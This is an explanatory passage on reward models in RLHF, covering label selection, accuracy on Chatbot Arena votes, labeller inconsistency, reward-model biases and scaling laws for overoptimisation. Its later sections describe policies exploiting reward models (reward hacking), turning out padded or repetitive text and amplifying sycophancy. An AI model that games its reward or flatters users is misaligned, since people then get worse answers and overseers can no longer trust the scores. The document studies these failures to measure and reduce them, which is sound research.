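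Developers can also choose which pairs to label. Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 Reddit comparisons. One set had the highest agreement between labellers, another had the lowest, a third covered the full range of agreement, and the fourth was random. The full range produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement pairs produced clearly the least accurate. Pairs with an obvious winner are easy to learn from, but they may not teach a model to judge less obvious cases.

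The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the reward models judged well. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The model trained on high-agreement pairs tracked factual consistency best, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the full range. The full-range model did better on relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence (0.54 against 0.35). There was only one small training set of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, two reward models with similar accuracy can be good at judging different things.

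Throwing away difficult pairs seems unwise. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to record their confidence in each choice. Low-confidence choices helped the reward model less than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

### Recent results on human votes

The largest recent tests use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and pick the better one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 of these votes, from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. The best reward model tested, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes that weren't ties, and a version about a ninth of its size matched 64.6%.

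*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for two reward models. One is the private model of Arena, the company behind the website, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than 5 million human preferences. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model with 8 billion parameters.

| Kind of question | Votes | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
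| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Arena's model correctly predicted about 75% of the 891 votes, and the public model about 62%. The samples are small, with a margin of error of about 6 points for Arena's model in coding and mathematics, but the overall gap is far too large to be due to chance. Arena's model has four times as many parameters, and its training data probably resembles the test votes more closely, so the comparison can't show how much each advantage contributed.

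Outside mathematics, even Arena's model scored only a few points above the InstructGPT reward models of 2022. That gap may understate the field's progress, because the newer votes come from untrained visitors and compare answers from much stronger language models on harder questions. *DualEval* doesn't measure how often two visitors agree about the same pair of answers. If they agree about 72% of the time, Arena's model predicts a visitor's vote slightly better than another visitor would, but if they agree more often, it may be worse.

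Low accuracy on single pairs wouldn't matter much for ranking language models if the errors were random, because they would average out over hundreds of questions. Li, Huang and colleagues tested this by ranking 18 leading models with each reward model and comparing the results with Arena's public leaderboards. For coding, mathematics and expert knowledge, the rankings from Arena's reward model had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the leaderboards, while those from the public reward model had correlations of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25 respectively. The public model's ranking was worst for expert knowledge, even though its accuracy there was only 6 points lower than that of Arena's model. Its errors must have consistently favoured some language models over others. Arena's reward model had an advantage here too, since the leaderboards also come from Arena votes.

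Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy, because most of its questions have four responses rather than two. Six reward models that its team built from 8-billion-parameter language models scored between 59.9% and 68.7%.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers mostly want a reward model so that they can train a good policy with it. Training a policy with every candidate reward model and asking people to judge the results is very expensive, so they test each candidate's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons and hope that it predicts how people would judge the policy.

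#### A test with human votes

Frick and colleagues tested this directly with nine reward models. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the responses, and the team paired its highest-scoring response, as the preferred answer, with a lower-scoring one. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, and put all nine copies on Chatbot Arena. Over six days, visitors cast 12,190 votes on these copies and three unmodified Llama models.

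The choice of reward model mattered. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B finished 44 points above the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 56% of head-to-head comparisons between them. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the Llama model they started from. Larger reward models did not always produce better copies. Nemotron was by far the largest of the nine, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a clearly better copy than the 20-billion-parameter version.

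The team then tried 12 metrics across 12 domains, looking for an inexpensive test that would have predicted these results. Seven metrics used the 16,038 human votes, divided into seven kinds of prompt, and the other five used five benchmarks with checkable answers. Simple pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the policies' results best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's success at reproducing the overall ranking of 20 language models had almost no predictive value. A reward model can apparently get such a ranking right by recognising which models are generally good, which doesn't help when all the responses come from one policy.

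A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the results even better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. Among these nine models, higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to go with worse results, so the top scorer would have been a poor choice for a developer.

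All of these correlations rest on nine policies. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95, and picking the best of many metrics overstates how good that metric is. The experiment also used only one base model and a training method in which the reward model scores a fixed set of responses once. In PPO, the policy keeps generating new responses and is trained to raise their scores, so it has more chances to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

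#### Best-of-N and PPO need different things

*RewardBench 2* compares reward models' benchmark scores with their results in PPO and best-of-N sampling. Some of the reward models started from a different model than the policy or learned from different prompts. These often did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N, but in PPO they did worse than reward models with a related starting model and similar training prompts.

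The six matched reward models mentioned above differed by almost 9 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO differed by less than one point in average score (59.5 to 60.4). The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced only the fourth-best policy. Once a reward model suits the policy and is reasonably accurate, a few more benchmark points seem to make little difference to the policy PPO produces.

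#### Accurate scores can be too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a mathematical reason why accuracy, which ignores the gaps between scores, isn't enough. The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy currently writes:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

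Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The paper proves that when this variance is low, both the reward model's score and the true quality of the responses improve slowly, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three answers, whose true quality is 0, 0.9 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, so it ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly. The first push that training gives each answer is its score minus the average score. These pushes are −0.01, 0 and +0.01 under A, and about −0.63, +0.37 and +0.27 under B. Training with B therefore suppresses the bad answer about 60 times faster. The policy eventually settles on the second-best answer, which is only slightly worse than the best.

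More training might not help A either. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, a gap of 0.01 makes the optimal policy only 1.2 times as likely to write the best answer as the second-best. It would still write the bad answer more than a quarter of the time.

Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would fix this example, but no single multiplier suits every policy, because a reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. GRPO rescales each group of scores automatically, but this can amplify noise. The paper concludes that different starting policies need different reward models. The PPO results in *RewardBench 2* are consistent with this, although low variance may not have caused them.

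### Whose judgement does a reward model copy?

Every accuracy figure so far measures agreement with a particular group of people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 21 labellers who answered Stiennon and colleagues' optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, about 85% had a degree, and none was over 60. Ouyang and colleagues also tested their reward models on labellers left out of the training data, but those labellers came from the same small pool, so the test doesn't measure how well the models predict the public's preferences.

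The labellers' employers also shape the labels. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases and hired labellers partly for agreeing with them. They told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect this made the reward model favour answers that hedge too much. They also asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the finished policy.

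#### What happens to the minority

A reward model gives each text one score, whoever reads it, so it has to average over disagreement. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a brief answer to some question and 40% prefer a detailed one. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model scores the brief answer $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than the detailed one, which accurately represents the split.

Training a policy on the reward model does not preserve the disagreement. The ideal policy for $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the brief answer's probability relative to the detailed one by about 3,300. Real training stops short of this, but it pushes the policy towards giving everyone the brief answer, so the 40% who prefer the detailed answer rarely get it.

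Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group, whose views should perhaps count for more. But to save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one person, so for those comparisons we can't tell whether a surprising label is a mistake or a view that many people share.

One alternative is to tell the reward model whose preference to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models do this. Each item contains a question, a user's profile and two responses, one written to satisfy that user's criteria and the other to violate them. The paper also checks whether reward models that score well on the benchmark produce better results when used for best-of-N and PPO. Because the rejected responses are written to break the user's criteria, the choices may be clearer than those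 a real user faces. An assistant would also need to have enough information about its users to fill in the profile.

#### Labels without a stable preference

Personalisation assumes that each person has a preference to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. These people may answer differently if asked the same question again.

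The team looked for this in two datasets where people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the share was 36%, although the matching was looser and some of the paired requests did differ in harm. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello", a polite offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

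Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They judged that 57% showed no real preference and 32% showed a preference made up on the spot. The cases were chosen because their ratings were inconsistent, so these percentages don't mean that most labels are meaningless.

In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators rated requests as less harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. More labels would average out random inconsistency, but not a systematic difference like this. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

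The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent without thinking carefully about any of them, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The ratings may also overstate how inconsistent annotators are, since people tend to compare responses more consistently than they rate them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

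The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention may not explain them. Other problems wouldn't show up as inconsistency. One labeller may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn a mix of the two meanings.

Random answers from labellers lower the highest accuracy that any reward model can reach. But if a certain wording sways most labellers in the same direction, a reward model can learn to respond to it too, which will raise its measured accuracy. Repeating some items in different words would reveal the problem, but would require some extra labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labels would produce a better reward model.

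## What do reward models get wrong, and what happens when a policy is trained against them?

When a reward model gets one in four human choices wrong, how much this matters depends on whether its errors follow a pattern. Errors with no pattern largely cancel out in rankings of policies and in training. For example, if such errors are about one unit per text, the average error over 1,000 texts is about 0.03 units.

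Suppose the reward model adds half a unit to the score of every response with a bulleted list. Scoring more texts doesn't reduce this error. A policy trained on these scores will write more lists, whether or not readers want them.

The line between random and systematic errors isn't fixed. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are random only in the sense that no one has noticed a pattern in them, and a policy that makes millions of attempts may still find one.

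### Which biases come from the labellers?

A reward model can copy a bias from its labellers or add one of its own. Accuracy tests catch only the second kind, because they measure agreement with the labellers.

#### Length

In the editing test described earlier, when labellers' improvements made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The paper's appendix gives these figures as 76.2% and 66.0%. It also shows that when the edits added words, people and the reward model preferred the improved version almost equally often, at 88.6% and 89.2%.

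People favoured the edits that added words, by about 12 points, perhaps because a longer summary can cover more of the post. The reward model favoured them by about 23 points, roughly doubling a tendency its labellers already had.

The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the posters had. Adjusting for length lowered the larger policy's win rate by about 5 points, to about 65%. The task capped summaries at 48 tokens, which left little room for padding, but a chatbot usually has much more room. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable.

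#### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature, such as list formatting or jargon, became stronger while the rest stayed much the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs.

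People and reward models both favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested formatting. The reward models probably learned this preference from their training data, since labellers had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of the comparisons where only one response was structured.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Labellers had favoured jargon only slightly in the training data (54.4%), so the reward models seem to have turned a weak tendency into a strong one. Across the five features tested, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward model's preference.

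Style can also outweigh correctness in a reward model's score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models of the time, scored the correct one higher only 46.6% of the time.

In one of their examples, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

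These results are from 2024, and newer reward models may do better. In RM-Bench, the better answer is the factually correct one, so the results don't show which answer labellers would have chosen. For chat questions, the concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens and the formatted incorrect ones averaged 489. Many labellers in a hurry might also have picked the longer answer.

#### Rewording

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. They paraphrased the text, added typos, and swapped letters for identical-looking characters with different digital codes. Ten leading reward models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance.

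In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score must have come from recognising the format.

Labellers can't prefer one character over another that looks the same to them, so this bias must come from the reward model. Some of the prefix bias described earlier may come from it too. If each rewording moves the score in an unpredictable direction, the errors partly cancel out during training. They become a problem once the policy learns wordings that reliably score higher.

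#### Flattery

Labellers are partly responsible for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose in a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

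*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a smaller and less consistent effect in three preference datasets. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the more flattering answer about half of the time. The reward models gave it the higher score about as often, but their preferences differed from the human majority's on about 40% of these pairs. AI judges were clearly worse, choosing the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time.

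A written rule against sycophancy may not stop a reward model from rewarding it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma supplied preferences while following Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but a reward model that scores responses on a list of named behaviours learned a positive weight for it from these preferences.

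Training can amplify even a small bias in the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring ones. Suppose flattery adds 0.1 to the score and the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.05$. The optimal policy then makes the ratio of flattering answers to equally good plain ones $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, times what it was in the starting policy.

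### Why the highest score tends to contain a large error

Errors with no pattern also do harm when a developer uses the scores to choose between responses. Take best-of-N sampling with 64 responses, and suppose that each score is the sum of true quality $q$ and an error $e$:

$$s = q + e$$

Let $q$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and the chance of ranking two random responses correctly is

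$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = 0.75$$

This is close to the accuracy of real reward models on human choices.

The largest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.34. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest score averages about 3.3 units above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that. On average, the chosen response is therefore about 1.7 units better than the mean response, and its score is about 1.7 units too high, even though the average error over all responses is zero.

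| Responses sampled | Score of the chosen one | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. With both averages at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

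Under this rule, the score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. More selection never makes things worse.

#### When very large errors are common

That conclusion depends on extreme errors being very rare. With normal errors, a total score of 4 is about 55 times more likely (by the normal density) to come from a quality of 2 and an error of 2 than from average quality and an error of 4, so a high score is decent evidence of quality.

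If the error has a heavy tail, so that one response in every $z^2$ has an error larger than $z$, the largest error is typically 8 to 10 among 64 responses and around 100 among 10,000. The best true quality among 10,000 responses is still only about 3.9, so the selected response is nearly always the one with the largest error. Its quality is unrelated to that error and therefore close to average. As N grows, the gain from selection shrinks towards zero.

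A reward model might make errors like this if it gives enormous scores to a few odd phrases or formats. But errors that are independent of quality, however large, can only bring the chosen texts back to average quality. The chosen texts can be worse than average only if the reward model overrates bad texts in particular.

### What people thought of heavily optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues found that heavy training against their reward model eventually made summaries worse. They used PPO to train policies against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the KL penalty to change how heavily they optimised each one. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

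People liked the summaries more after light training against the reward model. With further training, human approval fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually, the higher the reward model scored a summary, the less people liked it.

The paper includes summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. This averages more than 5 per token over 48 tokens, so training had made a typical token over 150 times as likely as before. Stiennon and colleagues describe these summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

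The team also tried best-of-N sampling with up to 2,048 summaries. At the same average score, people judged these summaries about as good as PPO's, but best-of-N stayed much closer to the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only about 6.6 for 2,048 samples.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing such curves precisely would take a very large number of human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

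The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient) reflects how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

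For best-of-N, setting the slope to zero shows that quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The whole gain disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If quality peaked at 1,000 samples, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion samples, so best-of-N is unlikely to do catastrophic damage in practice.

Reinforcement learning has no such protection, and its gain disappears at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. According to the formula, training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it takes to reach the peak would erase the entire gain.

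#### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model.

More comparisons also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much new data improved them, but going through the same data four times didn't.

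Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison included only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where extra length helps.

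Their experiment leaves out errors in the labels, because the gold model is right by definition. Real labellers can prefer text that only looks good, so a policy trained on human labels could exploit their errors as well as the reward model's.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Overoptimisation has appeared in several kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests methods such as direct preference optimisation, which don't train a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

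#### How much training can the data support?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues couldn't describe neatly. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and found the value of N at which best-of-N quality peaked.

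Their theory treats responses as random draws whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a typical prompt, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of about 3.2, so the limit from $K$ is 2.5 standard deviations. The perfect reward model in the earlier example achieved 2.3, close to this limit.

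The formula implies that drifting further from the starting policy stops helping once $K$ reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. It also implies steeply diminishing returns from adding data. If the peak gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%, and then doubling the data adds less than 3%.

In the experiments, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains for the smallest reward model, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but on either curve the gains slow sharply as $M$ grows. The pattern held when the team added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels.

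$\log M$ is not a suitable KL limit for PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and they got their KL-penalised results by reweighting responses they had already sampled.

#### A test with policies in training

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on creative writing. Their reward models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and output their judgements as text. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the reward model picked one, and direct preference optimisation moved the policy towards it. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on an Elo scale.

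Larger reward models clearly helped, even when they were larger than the policy, but quality still fell in some runs. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reward model and a policy of the same size, the policy peaked at 803 points and ended at 501.

Policy size had a less simple effect than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With reward models that wrote out their reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end. With reward models that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout the range tested. The first result suggests that a more capable policy can find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues measured the peak by KL divergence, not training steps, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs.

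The gold score also didn't capture obvious repetition across stories. In one of the better runs, 94% of the policy's stories at its highest-rated point began with the same line. Each story might seem fine on its own, but no one would want a collection of them. A reward model that scores one response at a time, or compares only two, can't detect this kind of repetition.

The gold model matched 79% of Reddit votes on stories written by people, but Raychev and colleagues had no human verdicts on the policies' stories. The true peak in human approval may therefore come earlier or later than the measured one. Aouad and colleagues' results have the same limitation, and both teams tested models much smaller than today's leading ones.

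### What reduces the damage?

#### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but the evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests. Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At any given distance, a penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping the run early, though the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

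Raychev and colleagues found that weaker regularisation worked better within the range they tested. Reducing the equivalent coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the strong penalty may have slowed policies too much for them to reach their best rating in that time. Longer runs might have favoured a stronger penalty.

If the penalty mostly slows optimization, developers can get much the same protection by stopping training at the right time. In Raychev and colleagues' main comparisons, policies trained against verdict-only reward models lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained against reasoning reward models lost 130. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of direct comparisons, so choosing the best checkpoint can make a large difference.

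The reward model's score can't identify that checkpoint because it keeps rising, so the samples need another judge. At the earlier price of $0.67 per comparison, having people judge 500 pairs at each of ten checkpoints would cost about $3,350, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. In the best-of-64 example, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the chosen response's true quality from 1.7 to 2.1, out of a possible 2.3.

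Real reward models share many errors, as the agreement figures for summaries suggested. For example, if labellers all like lists, every model in the ensemble will probably learn to score lists higher. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the average reaches only 1.8, and adding more models cannot take it past 1.9. This fits the conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

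#### Better training data

Developers can target a known bias directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither response showed a given bias and rewrote the rejected response to add it. The reward model then learned to prefer the unbiased response.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so reducing those preferences was an overcorrection. Developers should therefore check what people prefer before trying to remove a bias.

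Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This roughly halved the accuracy it lost when they changed the text, from 15.3 to 7.9 points on chat questions and from 16.6 to 8.7 on harder ones. It also helped with changes the model hadn't seen in training.

The improvement came with a 2 to 6 point drop in accuracy on the original questions, depending on the category. On safety questions, the new reward model was less accurate than the standard one even after rewording (73.1% against 75.3%). Still, when the team used the two reward models to improve a language model's outputs, those produced with the new one won up to 59% of comparisons.

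*From Constitutions to Control* proposes a more direct fix for reward models that score a list of named behaviours. The developer forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviours, such as sycophancy, and negative weights on desirable ones, though this only works for behaviours on the list.

#### Fresh labels on the policy's new responses

If quality falls because the policy has moved beyond the reward model's training data, new labels on the policy's latest responses should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict by how much. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. Each round contributes the gain for a distance of $d/k$, so the total is

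$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the new labels. At the distance where a single round's gain would peak, that gain is $\beta d$. Splitting the same distance into two rounds would therefore raise the gain by about 69%, and splitting it into four would more than double it.

These predictions are probably optimistic. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, that distances from successive rounds can be added together, and that the formula still works over short distances. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

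New labels also can't fix every error. Their benefit comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so the ordinary noise that makes a chosen response worse than its score suggests would remain. And if labellers consistently prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on their new labels will also score those answers higher.

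## Does a judge that writes out its reasons come closer to human judgement?

Unlike a standard reward model, an AI judge or a generative reward model usually writes an assessment before it gives a grade or picks a winner. Writing the assessment clearly helps when one response is objectively wrong, but it is much less clear that it helps predict what people prefer. In one direct comparison, a standard reward model predicted human votes better.

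### Three ways to produce a written verdict

The simplest way to get a judge that writes out its reasons is to prompt a general language model. Lambert gives the example of the prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, which instructs the model to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain the comparison briefly, and then choose the first answer, the second or a tie.

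Developers can also train a reward model to write a critique of a response before scoring it. In one design, CLoud (for "critique out loud"), a language model writes the critique, and a linear layer then computes a score from the response and critique together. The score is still a single number, so it can be used wherever a standard reward model's score can.

The third way is to train the judge itself by reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, did this at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, reads a prompt with one or more responses. It writes criteria suited to that prompt, assesses each response against them, and grades each from 1 to 10. Training had two stages:

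1. **Imitation.** An earlier DeepSeek model assessed responses for which the better one was already known, making three attempts at each question. The team kept the attempts that graded the right response highest and dropped questions that were too easy. This gave 186,000 examples, which they mixed with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** On 237,000 examples, the model earned +1 for giving the right response the highest grade and −1 otherwise.

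The second stage rewarded only the grades, so a poor assessment that led to the right grades received the same reward as a good one.

### Written criteria

A written list of criteria is called a rubric. In He, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, the prompt for grading summaries defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then asks for one grade from 1 to 10. A judge can also grade each criterion separately, and software can combine the grades $g_k$ using weights $w_k$:

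$$s = \sum_k w_k\, g_k$$

The weight given to each criterion can change which text wins. Suppose one summary gets 4 for accuracy, 9 for coverage and 9 for clarity, and another gets 8, 6 and 6. With equal weights, the first wins by 7.3 to 6.7. If accuracy counts for 50%, coverage for 30% and clarity for 20%, the second wins by 7.0 to 6.5.

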